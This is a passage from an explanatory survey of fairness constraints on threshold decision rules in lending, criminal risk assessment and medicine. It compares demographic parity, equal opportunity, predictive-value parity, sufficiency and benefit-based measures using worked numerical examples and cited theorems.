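| Equal opportunity | p − c + μp > 0 |
| Equal false positive rates | p − c + μ(1 − p) > 0 |

Each left-hand side is a straight line in p. Under demographic parity the line always slopes upwards, so the bank accepts people above some cut-off. Under equal opportunity the slope depends on μ, but the line is always at −c when p = 0, because someone who is certain to default costs the bank c and has no effect on the true positive rate. Since the line starts below zero, it can only cross zero if it slopes upwards. Under equal false positive rates the line is always at 1 − c when p = 1, which is above zero, so again it can only cross zero if it slopes upwards. So under all three constraints, if the bank accepts some people in a group and rejects others, it accepts those with the higher p.

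Thresholds are still optimal if the regulator tolerates a small gap. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives their form for demographic parity when the aim is accuracy. If the most accurate rule is already within the tolerance, it remains optimal. Otherwise each group gets its own threshold, which moves further for a smaller group. The first condition in the table shows the same dependence on group size. The penalty per person is the penalty on the gap divided by the group's size, so if one group is nine times as large as the other, its threshold moves a ninth as far.

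### When the best applicants lose out

Positive predictive value (PPV) parity requires that the same share of borrowers repay their loans in every group. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) point out in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* that a bank can check PPV parity from the loans it made, without knowing whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

Let k be the PPV that every group must have. In each group, the average p among accepted people must then be k, which is the same as requiring that

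E[D(p − k)] = 0

With a price μ on this condition, the bank accepts a person if

p − c + μ(p − k) > 0

The line now always equals k − c at p = k. If lending is profitable at all, k is above c and this value is positive. But k is somewhere in the middle of the range, so the line can tilt either way around this point. If μ is below −1, the line slopes downwards and the bank uses an upper-bound threshold, accepting everyone *below* a cut-off.

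A small example shows why a bank would want such a rule. Suppose ten applicants from one group have success probabilities of 10%, 20% and so on, up to 100%. Their average is 55%, but matching the other group requires a PPV of 45%. A lower-bound threshold can't produce it, because rejecting the weakest applicants only raises the average. The bank can lower the average only by rejecting strong applicants. Without the two strongest, the remaining eight average exactly 45%, and no larger selection has that average. Each loan is worth k − c on average, so a bank with c = 0.3 wants to make as many loans as possible and rejects the two safest applicants.

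In general, the best rule for a given target k is a lower-bound threshold in any group whose base rate is below k and an upper-bound threshold in any group whose base rate is above k (Baumann and colleagues, Theorem 3). The decision maker then tries different values of k and keeps the most profitable one.

They illustrate this with simulated borrowers. A repaid loan earns 7 and a default loses 3, so c is 0.3. Group 0 has 20,000 people and a base rate of 39%, and group 1 has 2,000 people and a base rate of 60%. With a single cut-off at 0.3, 51% of accepted borrowers repay in group 0 and 63% in group 1. Under PPV parity, the most profitable rule accepts people in group 0 above 0.37 and people in group 1 only *below* 0.84, which gives both groups a PPV of 56%.

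The simulation's beta distributions imply that the bank rejects about 246 of the 2,000 people in group 1, about 220 of whom would have repaid. Its profit is about 31,500, compared with 34,000 without the constraint. With the best pair of lower-bound thresholds, the bank would lend to everyone in group 1 and raise group 0's threshold to 0.44, for a profit of only about 30,500. The bank loses less by rejecting good borrowers in the small group than by turning away many profitable ones in the large group. Baumann and colleagues find that lower-bound thresholds are best again when the two groups are equally large and nothing else changes.

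Zeng and colleagues give a condition that rules out the reversal. If the lowest PPV of any group under the decision maker's unconstrained rule is at least as high as the highest base rate of any group, every optimal rule uses lower-bound thresholds. This always holds when c is at least as high as every base rate, which is plausible for a lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the simulation, the lowest PPV is 51% and the highest base rate is 60%, so the condition fails whether group 1 is small or large, but group 1 gets an upper-bound threshold only when it is small. Zeng and colleagues also prove that, under a mild technical assumption, lower-bound thresholds stop being optimal once the highly qualified group is a small enough share of the population. They recommend choosing another fairness measure when their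 condition fails.

### Which group faces the higher bar?

Even when the solution uses ordinary thresholds, PPV parity can move them in the opposite direction from equal opportunity. So can false omission rate (FOR) parity, which requires that the share of rejected people who would have repaid be the same in every group.

The next table applies each constraint to the earlier example of two groups of equal size, with c = 0.5 and base rates of 1/2 in group 1 and 1/3 in group 0.

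| Constraint | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 | TPR, group 1 | TPR, group 0 | Profit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Demographic parity | 0.618 | 0.382 | 62% | 67% | 91% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.596 | 0.402 | 64% | 64% | 94% |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.570 | 0.430 | 67% | 60% | 97% |
| FOR parity | 0.464 | 0.527 | 79% | 46% | 99% |
| PPV parity | 0.447 | 0.585 | 80% | 37% | 97% |

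With a single cut-off, 75% of borrowers repay in group 1 and 67% in group 0, because more of group 1's borrowers are far above the cut-off. To equalize these repayment rates, the bank becomes stricter with group 0 and more lenient with group 1. A person in group 0 who would repay then has a 37% chance of getting a loan, down from 50%.

Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, give a similar example and call the result "blatantly unfair" because the socially advantaged group faces the lower threshold. They suspect the pattern is common. It appears whenever high scores are relatively more frequent in the advantaged group across the whole range of scores, and they find it in the COMPAS data on reoffending.

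Baumann and colleagues also use COMPAS data, with their own risk model. As in their earlier example, Y=1 means reoffending and D=1 detention, so a lower threshold is worse for the defendant. The base rate is 40% among Caucasian defendants and 49% among the others. Correct decisions are again worth 1, and the three rows differ in the value assigned to errors.

| Value of errors | Single cut-off | PPV parity (Caucasian / other) | FOR parity (Caucasian / other) |
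|---|---|---|---|
| Both −1 | 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.57 / 0.47 |
| Wrongful detention −10, wrongful release −1 | 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.62 |
| Wrongful detention −1, wrongful release −10 | 0.15 | 0.27 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

Neither constraint raises the threshold for non-Caucasian defendants in any of the six cases, and in four of them the constraint lowers it. Under PPV parity in the last row, the court detains every non-Caucasian defendant with a risk above 5%, which is almost all of them, while it becomes more lenient with Caucasian defendants. Baumann and colleagues add that if the non-Caucasian group were much smaller, the best rule would release its most dangerous members.

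FOR parity has its largest effect in the second row. With a cut-off of 0.85, the court releases nearly everyone, so the share of released people who reoffend is close to each group's base rate (38% and 46%). To equalize these shares at 40%, the court has to release nearly all Caucasian defendants and detain many more non-Caucasian defendants. The paper's text attributes this to a lower base rate among non-Caucasian defendants, but its figures show a higher one.

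FOR parity can also reverse a threshold. When the common FOR is above a group's base rate, rejecting everyone in that group would make its FOR too low, so the decision maker accepts the group's *worst* members and rejects the rest.

The table also shows that an audit of PPV parity can give different results for the same model. With the single cut-off, PPV is equal at 92% in the second row but is 42% for one group and 50% for the other in the third. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended its tool by arguing that it satisfied PPV and FOR parity. Baumann and colleagues object that a model can't satisfy these criteria in general, because whether it does depends on where the court puts the cut-off.

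### Sufficiency and random rejections

Sufficiency, as applied to decisions, combines PPV parity and FOR parity. A loan approval then means the same chance of repayment in every group, and so does a rejection. If the common PPV is k, the common FOR is f and a group's base rate is π, the share of the group that the bank accepts must be

(π − f)/(k − f)

Sufficiency fixes both how many people the bank accepts in each group and what fraction of them repay. A threshold is a single number, and the one that accepts the right number of people will usually select people whose repayment rate is higher than sufficiency requires.

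In the example with two equally large groups, the best rule under sufficiency has a PPV of 74% and an FOR of 26%. Group 0 gets an ordinary threshold at about 0.61. In group 1 the bank has to accept half the applicants, but doing so with a threshold at 0.50 would produce a PPV of 75% and an FOR of 25%. To bring these to 74% and 26%, the bank can ignore the scores of about 4% of group 1 and lend to half of those people at random. It keeps 94% of its profit.

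Baumann and colleagues call a rule unfair within a group if it accepts one member and rejects another with a higher p. By their Theorem 4, the best rule under sufficiency is unfair within every group but one. As in the example, this happens because thresholds that give every group the same PPV can give them different FORs. To equalize the FORs, the rule must make worse decisions in every group whose FOR is below the highest.

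The theorem is worded too strongly. Baumann and colleagues mention an exceptional PPV at which group thresholds also equalize FOR. In the example, those thresholds are 5/9 and 2/3. At c = 0.5 the bank earns slightly more with another rule, but at c = 0.6 this pair is the best rule under sufficiency, and nobody loses out to a weaker applicant from the same group.

Sufficiency prevents the extreme reversal that PPV parity allows. A group's base rate is an average over its accepted and rejected people, so it lies between the group's PPV and FOR. If the common PPV were above one group's base rate and below the other's, the common FOR would have to be below the lower base rate and above the higher one, which is impossible. The bank therefore can't favour the strongest applicants in one group and the weakest in the other.

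These results assume a continuous score. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, solve the problem exactly for scores with a limited number of values, such as the ten COMPAS scores. For each group, they map every pair of PPV and FOR that a rule can produce. Points on the edge of this region come from threshold rules that randomise at one score at most, and the bank can reach the interior by following the threshold for some people and ignoring the scores of others. The best rule under sufficiency is on the edge of the area shared by all the groups' regions. A point there is usually on the edge of one group's region and inside the others.

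For white and black borrowers in the FICO data, with both kinds of error weighted equally, the most accurate rule has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 91% for white borrowers and 79% for black borrowers, and false omission rates (FOR) of 20% and 13%. Applying the method to enforce sufficiency gives both groups a PPV of 91% and a FOR of 23%, and lowers accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%. The bank raises the threshold for black applicants until 91% of those accepted repay, and it randomises among white applicants. Equal opportunity, by contrast, lowered the threshold for black applicants in the 2016 case study. The loss of accuracy under sufficiency is modest, but the constraint does not help the group with less access to credit.

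### Can PPV always be equalized?

Baumann and colleagues derive the best rule under PPV parity, but Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can equalize PPV by post-processing a calibrated score. A score is calibrated within each group if, for example, 70% of the group's members with a score of 0.7 have Y=1.

The two findings are compatible because they make different assumptions about the score. In the counterexample of Canetti and colleagues, everyone in a group has the same score, for example 0.3 in one group and 0.5 in the other. The score is calibrated, but 30% of accepted borrowers repay in the first group and 50% in the second, no matter whom the bank accepts. Baumann and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that each group has members at every value of p between 0 and 1.

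Whether groups can have the same PPV generally depends on whether their scores overlap. The PPV of a rule based on a calibrated score is the average score of the people it accepts, so a group can have exactly the PPVs between its lowest and highest scores. Canetti and colleagues show that if the same scores occur in all groups, group thresholds can produce any common PPV between the highest base rate and the top score. Lower-bound thresholds do not work below the highest base rate, so a common PPV in that range needs the upper-bound thresholds of Baumann and colleagues.

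A single cut-off for everyone does much worse. Canetti and colleagues construct a case in which it equalizes PPV only if it accepts only people with the top score. Calibration makes a given score mean the same thing in every group, but PPV is an average over everyone above the cut-off, and one group may have more people far above it.

Canetti and colleagues also prove that group thresholds can't always equalize both PPV and FOR, even when the same scores occur in every group. (They use the negative predictive value, which is 1 − FOR.) In their proof, both groups have a base rate of one half, but one group's scores are spread evenly and the other's are bunched around the middle. No choice of thresholds makes the two groups match on both measures. Randomization often solves this, but according to Benger and Ligett, the groups' regions may not overlap at all, and this becomes more likely as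 the number of groups increases. When the regions don't overlap, the only rules that equalize both measures treat everyone in at least one group alike.

### One condition per group, or two

Whether thresholds suffice depends mostly on how many conditions each group has to meet. Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates, PPV parity and FOR parity each impose one condition per group once the common target is set, and a threshold has one number to adjust. Equalized odds and sufficiency impose two conditions per group, so they generally require randomisation or another departure from a threshold, unless the groups' curves meet at a useful point.

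Conditional statistical parity may involve dozens of conditions, but it fits this pattern because each subgroup has only one condition and gets its own threshold. A cap on the total number of loans also fits, because it applies to all groups together and only helps determine the common target.

As with PPV parity, the direction of the threshold depends on the line that decides who is accepted, not on the number of conditions. Checking that line works for any constraint in which a person's contribution is linear in p, including constraints on the benefit to the people the decisions are about.

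### Why the criteria conflict

A decision maker can't escape the choice between these constraints by meeting all of them. The definitions of the rates imply that, in every group,

PPV/(1 − PPV) = π/(1 − π) · TPR/FPR

If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR but different base rates, their PPVs must differ, unless the rule accepts nobody with Y=0 or nobody with Y=1. In the example, the best rule under sufficiency has a TPR of 74% in group 1 and 34% in group 0, a wider gap than the 75% and 50% under a single cut-off. Benger and Ligett look for the rule closest to equalized odds among those that satisfy sufficiency. This rule is often nearly as accurate as the best one, but for given overall rates its distance from equalized odds is proportional to the difference in base rates.

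Scores face the same conflict before anyone sets a threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues on scores that are calibrated in each group. Except in degenerate cases, such a score can't also have the same average in both groups among people with Y=1 and the same average among people with Y=0. The argument is short. Call these two averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

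π = πx + (1 − π)y

Unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0), only one base rate satisfies this equation for given x and y, so two groups with different base rates can't share both averages.

Both sides in the dispute over COMPAS could therefore cite correct figures. The news organisation ProPublica showed that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to be labelled high-risk. But the scores are close to calibrated. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants reoffended.

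Canetti and colleagues propose a partial solution in which the algorithm defers some decisions to another process, such as a judge or a more expensive assessment. With two thresholds per group, the algorithm decides only the cases with the highest and lowest scores, and PPV and FOR can then be equal across groups among the people it decides about. If it instead defers people at random, with probabilities that depend on score and group, it can give the people it does decide about the same score distribution in every group, so that the true and false positive rates match as well. The conflict returns once the other process has decided the deferred cases, because the base rates of the full groups still differ.

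## What if fairness is measured by benefit to the people affected?

Under equal opportunity, every qualified applicant who gets a loan counts the same, whether the loan saves a family's home or beats another bank's offer by a few dollars. Equal true positive rates therefore mean equal benefits only if qualified people gain equally from acceptance. Anyone who doubts that they do can assign a value to the benefit and compare the groups by that value.

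### Four values for the applicant

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, assign each combination of decision and outcome a value to the person decided about. This *decision-subject utility* has the same four cells as the decision-maker utility, but the numbers can be very different. For example, v₁₀ is the value to an applicant of getting a loan (decision 1) and defaulting (outcome 0).

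Each familiar rate is the average of this utility once you choose the four values and which people to include. A dash marks a value that doesn't affect the average.

| Rate | Average over | v₁₁ | v₁₀ | v₀₁ | v₀₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Everyone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TPR | People with Y=1 | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| FPR | People with Y=0 | – | 1 | – | 0 |
| PPV | People with D=1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
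| FOR | People with D=0 | – | – | 1 | 0 |

Demographic parity counts a loan as equally good for people who repay and people who default. PPV parity applies only to borrowers and counts repayment as the benefit. FOR parity is hard to interpret as a comparison of benefits, because it counts rejected people as better off if they would have repaid.

For people with Y=1, a group's average utility is

v₀₁ + (v₁₁ − v₀₁)·TPR

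If acceptance and rejection are each worth the same to qualified people in every group, equal average benefits and equal true positive rates (TPRs) are equivalent. If these values differ between groups, equalizing the averages can require a higher or lower TPR in one group than in the other. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to every qualified person, while rejection is worth 0 in group 1, whose members can borrow from relatives, and −1 in group 0, whose members can't. With a TPR of 60% in both groups, the average is 0.6 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0, and the bank would have to accept 80% of qualified people in group 0 to close the gap. Now suppose that rejection is worth 0 to everybody but a loan is worth 2 in group 0. A loan again makes twice as much difference there, but the averages are now 0.6 and 1.2, so equality requires the bank to lower group 0's TPR to 30%. The comparison between groups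 therefore depends on the levels of the values as well as their differences, whereas the decision maker's own choice depends only on the differences between the four values.

### Who has a claim to the benefit?

Equal opportunity also assumes that only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, and that what happens to defaulters is irrelevant. Baumann and colleagues call the feature that separates people with different claims, here Y, the *claim differentiator*.

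Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, explain when Y can play this role. Economists who model equality of opportunity divide the causes of a person's success into circumstances, such as family background, and "effort", which covers everything the person is accountable for. In the version named after the philosopher John Rawls, people with the same effort must have the same prospects whatever their circumstances. Equalized odds fits this model if everyone with the same Y is equally accountable for it. That is a strong assumption in lending, where a borrower's ability to repay may depend on having a parent who can help.

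A rival version, luck egalitarianism, measures effort by a person's rank within their own group. Heidari and colleagues give the example of two women, Alice and Anna, who have five and three years of education, and two men, Bob and Ben, who have five and seven. Under the Rawlsian version, Alice should have the same job prospects as Bob. Under the luck egalitarian version, she should have the same prospects as Ben, because she is the better educated of the women and he is the better educated of the men.

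In *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, Blandin and Kash (2023) change the definition of a qualified person to someone for whom an available decision would benefit both that person and the decision maker. When a loan is always good for the applicant and never changes whether they repay, this is the same as Y=1. The definitions differ when the decision affects the outcome. For instance, some defendants might reoffend only if a court detains them. If it does, ordinary equal opportunity doesn't count them as qualified for release, because they reoffended. Blandin and Kash count everyone who would not reoffend if released, whatever the court decides. This requires estimating what each detained person would have done if released.

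Blandin and Kash also compare six classification algorithms on the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 loan applications, with men and women as the groups. A bad loan costs the lender 5 and a missed good one costs 1. The algorithms seemed to trade fairness against cost under demographic parity or equal opportunity, but when fairness was measured by benefit, the fairer algorithms also cost the lender less. This finding depends largely on how benefit is defined. Blandin and Kash assume that applicants share the lender's costs, and they count every result except default as good for the applicant. A lender that rejected everybody would therefore get a perfect fairness score.

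### Alternatives to equality

Once the benefit is quantified, a regulator could ask for things other than equality. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a cancer drug that cures everyone but gives some patients severe side effects. Measured by healthy life lost over the next year, a cure without side effects is worth 0, no treatment −0.4, and a cure with side effects −0.8. Treatment is then better for a patient only if p, the probability of no side effects (Y=1), is above 0.5. The hospital also treats only patients above 0.5, because of cost. Fewer minority patients qualify, because the drug's trials underrepresented them and they suffer side effects more often.

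To reach demographic parity, the hospital would have to treat minority patients with p below 0.5, refuse majority patients with p above 0.5, or both. Either change makes the affected patients worse off on average. This is levelling down, as in Fairlearn's hospital example, except that here both groups can lose.

Baumann and colleagues describe three alternatives from theories of distributive justice:

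- *Maximin*, which Rawls defended, chooses the rule that gives the worst-off group the highest possible average utility.
- *Prioritarianism* maximises a weighted sum of the groups' averages, with a weight above 1 on the worst-off group.
- *Sufficientarianism* requires every group's average to reach a fixed minimum and permits any inequality above it.

In the cancer example, maximin leaves the hospital's original rule in place, since no other rule would be better for either group.

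### Thresholds for any fairness score

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) shows how a decision maker should trade its own utility against such measures for a wide class of cases. The paper assumes that the decision maker would choose D=Y if it knew Y, so the break-even point c lies between 0 and 1. The four values for the applicant can be anything, and can differ between groups but not within them. A *fairness score* is any single number calculated from the groups' average utilities, such as the gap between two groups, which the decision maker should make small, or the average of the worst-off group, which it should make large.

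A rule is *Pareto-optimal* if no other rule improves either decision-maker utility or the fairness score without lowering the other. The Pareto-optimal rules make up the *Pareto frontier*. It includes every degree of partial fairness, so a regulator who tolerates a gap of 0.05 and one who tolerates none can both find their best rule on it.

Theorem 3.1 concerns a single group that must receive a fixed average benefit. The average can be taken over all members of the group, over those with a given outcome, or over those who get a given decision. Among all rules that produce exactly this average, the one with the highest utility for the decision maker applies a threshold to p and accepts either everyone above it or everyone below it.

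Theorem 3.3 extends this to the whole population by showing that every Pareto-optimal rule applies a deterministic threshold on p in each group. If a rule treated one group in some other way, then by Theorem 3.1 a threshold could give that group the same average benefit and the decision maker more utility. The fairness score depends only on the groups' average benefits, so it would stay the same, and the original rule would not be Pareto-optimal.

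Therefore, no model that uses the same features can beat the best group thresholds. To locate the frontier, an auditor needs the size of each group, the distribution of p within each group, the two sets of utilities, and the score, but not any individual's p.

The theorems don't cover equalized odds or sufficiency, because each needs two scores. If p takes only a few values, the rule may have to randomise among people exactly at the threshold. Wilms and Heitz also don't mention an exception, which occurs when acceptance starts to benefit the applicant and the decision maker at the same p, as in the cancer example. The two gains are then proportional, so all rules that give a group the same average benefit are equally good for the decision maker, and some Pareto-optimal rules don't use thresholds.

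### The swap argument

The proof of Theorem 3.1 works by changing decisions about two sets of people in the same group so that their total gain stays the same. A person's expected gain from acceptance is

g(p) = p(v₁₁ − v₀₁) + (1 − p)(v₁₀ − v₀₀)

If everyone gains from a loan, the lender can swap weaker applicants for stronger ones, as it can under equal opportunity, until it is using an ordinary threshold and lending only to applicants who score above it. The same argument works if acceptance harms everyone, as when the decision is whom to detain.

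The result changes if some people gain and others lose. Suppose repaying a loan is worth +1 to the borrower, defaulting −1 and rejection 0. Then

g(p) = 2p − 1

which is negative below p = 1/2. An applicant with p = 0.4 can expect to lose 0.2 from a loan, and one with p = 0.6 to gain 0.2. If a lender with c = 1/3 has rejected both, it can accept both. The total gain stays the same and the lender profits from each loan. It can keep adding such pairs until everyone on one side of 1/2 has a loan.

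If everyone above 1/2 has a loan, the remaining decisions concern people below 1/2, and the usual swaps lead to a lower-bound threshold. If everyone below 1/2 has a loan instead, the lender has to choose among people above 1/2. A loan at p = 0.6 earns the lender 1.33 per unit of borrower gain, while a loan at p = 0.9 earns only 0.71. A lender that must limit the group's total gain will therefore lend to people just above 1/2 and turn away the safest applicants.

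The price on the gap between groups gives the same answer. With μ as the price, the lender accepts a person if

p − c + μ(2p − 1) > 0

For c = 1/3 and μ = −1, the left-hand side is 2/3 − p, so the lender accepts only people with p below 2/3.

Wilms and Heitz prove that upper-bound thresholds can be optimal in the unconditional case only if g(p) changes sign between 0 and 1. For these borrowers, lending to everyone in a group with base rate π gives an average gain of 2π − 1. When c is below 1/2, the best rule is a lower-bound threshold if the target is above that average and an upper-bound threshold if it is below. The lender therefore switches to an upper-bound threshold for a group with a high base rate when it has to lower that group's average benefit to another group's level, much as under PPV parity.

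### The synthetic experiment

Wilms and Heitz test this on two simulated groups of equal size. The success probabilities follow beta distributions with means of 0.45 in group 0 and 0.625 in group 1. The lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 0.5 on a default, so c is 1/3. For each group they try 1,000 thresholds in both directions, which makes four million combinations, and keep those that no other combination beats. The fairness score is the gap between the groups' average benefits.

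When a loan is worth 1 to every borrower, the score is the gap in acceptance rates, and every rule on the frontier uses lower-bound thresholds. When repayment is worth +1 and default −1, lower-bound thresholds are best for both groups only if the gap is above 0.18. For smaller gaps, the best rule combines a lower-bound threshold for group 0 with an upper-bound threshold for group 1.

Their distributions imply the following figures, to which the table adds the maximin rule:

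| Rule | Accepted in group 0 | Accepted in group 1 | Average benefit, group 0 / group 1 | Lender's utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | p above 0.33 | p above 0.33 | 0.01 / 0.27 | 100% |
| Equal benefit, lower-bound thresholds only | p above 0.43 | p above 0.84 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 40% |
| Equal benefit, any rule | p above 0.44 | p below 0.73 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 64% |
| Maximin | p above 0.50 | p above 0.33 | 0.08 / 0.27 | 92% |

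Partial fairness has a strange effect here too. As the permitted gap shrinks from its original 0.26, the lender at first lowers the threshold for group 1, because loans to people who will probably default reduce that group's average benefit at little cost to the lender. Once the gap is just under 0.2, everyone in group 1 has a loan. To shrink it further, the lender starts rejecting people in group 1, beginning with those who have the highest scores.

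The paper's only test on real data doesn't involve benefits of this kind. It uses the Adult Income data from the US census to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and measures fairness by the gap in acceptance rates. Wilms and Heitz fitted a logistic regression to 5,000 people and applied pairs of lower-bound thresholds to 40,222 others. At every level of fairness, the best pairs were more accurate than the rules found by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente's algorithm, which searches for good trade-offs during training. The algorithm's model imitated group thresholds without access to the protected attribute. The comparison slightly favours the thresholds, because Wilms and Heitz picked the best pairs on the same people they used to measure accuracy. Whether upper-bound thresholds would appear with real borrowers and realistic values remains untested.

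### Could such a rule be fair?

Under the equal-benefit rule with the upper-bound threshold, the lender rejects 29% of group 1. These people have an average repayment chance of 81%, they would gain more from a loan than anyone else in their group, and the lender would profit from lending to them. The lender also accepts everyone in the group with a repayment chance below 1/2, who can expect to lose from the loan.

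The upper-bound rule equalizes the average benefit and costs the lender far less than equality with lower-bound thresholds. It also raises group 0's average from 0.01 to 0.07. But the maximin rule raises that average slightly more and leaves group 1 as it was, so group 0 can gain without anyone in group 1 losing out. Nobody in either group has a lower expected benefit under maximin than under the upper-bound rule. In group 0, the only people who lose their loans have p between 0.44 and 0.50, and those loans would have harmed them on average. In group 1, the safest applicants get their loans back, and people with p below 0.33 no longer get loans that would probably hurt them. The lender also does better. The upper-bound rule could count as fair only to someone who values equal group averages for their own sake, even when everyone would expect to do at least as well without them.

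Maximin, prioritarian and sufficientarian scores never fall when a group's benefit rises, which prevents the reversal in ordinary lending. If people who repay gain at least as much from a loan as people who default, a lender that uses an upper-bound threshold to meet a group's target could do better for both itself and the group by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone. A reversal can still occur under these scores in a programme that harms people with Y=1 and helps people with Y=0.

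However, maximin is meant to help group 0 by cutting its acceptance rate from 77% to 37%, which many of the rejected applicants might resent. Whether this helps the group depends on how much a default harms borrowers. If a default lowered a borrower's utility by 0.5 instead of 1, the break-even point for borrowers would be 1/3, the same as the lender's, and the unconstrained rule would already be the best possible for both groups. Baumann and colleagues concede that such values are hard to define in practice, and they cite Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, who show that constraints based on wrong values can harm the groups they are meant to protect.

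### Gains that depend on the person

All of this assumes the four values are constant within a group. If they depend on a person's other features, a score and a group are no longer enough, as they were not when the lender's own payoff depended on the size of the loan.

In *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah study utilities of this kind and adapt two ideas from the economics of dividing resources. *Group equitability* requires the members of two groups to have the same average utility from their own outcomes. *Group envy-freeness* requires that the members of a group, on average, like their own outcomes at least as much as they would like the other group's. The two can differ when people's preferences differ. If one person wants outcome A, another wants B and both get B, neither envies the other, but their utilities are unequal. When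 everyone values a loan at 1 and a rejection at 0, both ideas reduce to demographic parity, or to equal opportunity if the comparison covers only qualified people. They also cover a proposal by Ramnarayan for lending, under which the harm of a wrongful rejection depends on the applicant's wealth and groups must bear the same average harm.

Measuring fairness this way creates a problem for post-processing. Hossain and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that a classifier built without access to people's utilities can guarantee fairness only in trivial ways. To guarantee group equitability, it must make every outcome equally likely for each person in both groups, which for loans means a coin toss. To guarantee that neither group envies the other, it must give each person the same probability of each outcome as everyone else. Any other classifier would be unfair under some possible utilities.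 Suppose one member of a group has a lower chance of some outcome than the other group's average. If that person cares only about that outcome and the rest of the group is indifferent between all outcomes, the group envies the other.

This is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible set of utilities, and a bank usually knows at least that applicants prefer a loan to a rejection. The 2016 method escapes it only by assuming how much they prefer it. A bank that knows each applicant's gain g(x) can repair the method much as it would if its own payoffs varied between people, by accepting those for whom

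p − c + μg(x) > 0

with one μ for each group. But the bank first has to find out what a loan is worth to each of them.

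## What changes when later effects count?

Immediate utility includes only the direct gains and losses from each decision. After a lender adopts equal opportunity, it may buy better data, its borrowers' credit scores will rise or fall, and future applicants may put more or less effort into qualifying. Any of these effects can change which rule is best.

### Will the decision maker invest in better predictions?

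Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity improves a lender's incentives. Without a constraint, a small group "may not be worth figuring out how to classify", so its qualified members miss out on loans, and they can't improve the lender's model themselves. Under equal opportunity, the lender must accept them at the same rate as qualified applicants from other groups. If it can't identify them, it must also accept many applicants who will default. The lender then bears the cost of poor prediction, which it can reduce by collecting better data.

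We can roughly gauge the size of this effect using the earlier example of post-processing a yes-or-no decision. Half of each group had Y=1, and all errors counted equally. The old rule had a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 60% in group A, compared with 20% and 80% in group B. Suppose better data would bring group A to group B's rates. The table shows how many errors the bank would avoid per 10,000 applicants.

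| Constraint | A is 10% of applicants | A is 1% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5 |
| Equal opportunity | 175 | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 656 | 656 |

Under equal opportunity, the data are worth 3.5 times as much to the bank as without a constraint. Under equalized odds, the value of the data doesn't depend on the size of group A, because the bank has to classify everybody as badly as it classifies A. Hardt and colleagues likewise call the incentive under equalized odds much stronger.

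Equalized odds also gives the bank less incentive to improve its predictions for the group it already predicts well. If A is 10% of applicants and the bank could improve B's rates to 10% and 90%, the improvement would avoid 900 errors without a constraint, 838 under equal opportunity and 156 under equalized odds.

The argument depends on the assumptions that better data exist and cost less than the errors they prevent, and that the lender stays in the market. A bank that finds a group expensive to serve might close branches where the group lives so that fewer of its members apply. Someone also has to measure the true positive rates, which is hard when the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

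The evidence is mostly theoretical and mixed. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) supports the argument. Errors in one group's data don't affect an unconstrained firm's decisions about the other group, so the firm has little reason to correct a small group's data. A fairness constraint links the two groups' thresholds, so correcting that data helps the firm with both groups. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025) finds that the gains from a fairness intervention can completely offset its cost in a large market. In a small market, the intervention can stop the market from forming, or leave the group it was meant to help with less data and less accurate predictions.

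A firm may also comply without collecting new data. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) warns that enforcing a fairness metric on the old data may only worsen performance for the majority. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a metric that becomes harder to satisfy as a minority's share of the data grows, so a firm could pass by collecting less data on that minority. Equal opportunity avoids this flaw because it doesn't weight groups by size. In the Philadelphia Fed study, a better model made up for the loss from the constraint, but the lender would have gained from that model anyway, so the study doesn't show that a constraint leads firms to invest.

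The investment changes the score, but the best rule under equal opportunity is still one threshold per group for any exact score.

### Do the loans help the people who get them?

A loan can hurt a borrower who defaults. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu and colleagues ask what a lending rule does to a group's average credit score after one round of loans. Repayment raises a borrower's score by a fixed amount, default lowers it by a fixed amount, and rejected applicants keep the score they had. In their simulation the gain is 75 points and the loss is 150, so someone with success probability p can expect a change of

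75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is positive if p is above 2/3. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at p = 0.8. It therefore turns away people between 2/3 and 0.8 who would on average have gained from a loan.

The *outcome curve* plots the average change in a group's score against the share of the group that gets loans, starting with the safest applicants. It starts at zero and rises as long as the next borrower's p is above 2/3, then falls and eventually becomes negative. Liu and colleagues assume that every loan profitable for the bank also benefits the borrower on average. Under this assumption, a profit-maximising bank never lends past the peak and never lowers a group's average score.

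A fairness constraint moves the group along this curve:

- If the bank lends somewhat more than it would for profit alone, the group's average rises further than before (*relative improvement*).
- If it lends so much more that the curve has fallen back below the profit-maximising level, the group gains less than before (*relative harm*). The same is true if it lends less than it would for profit.
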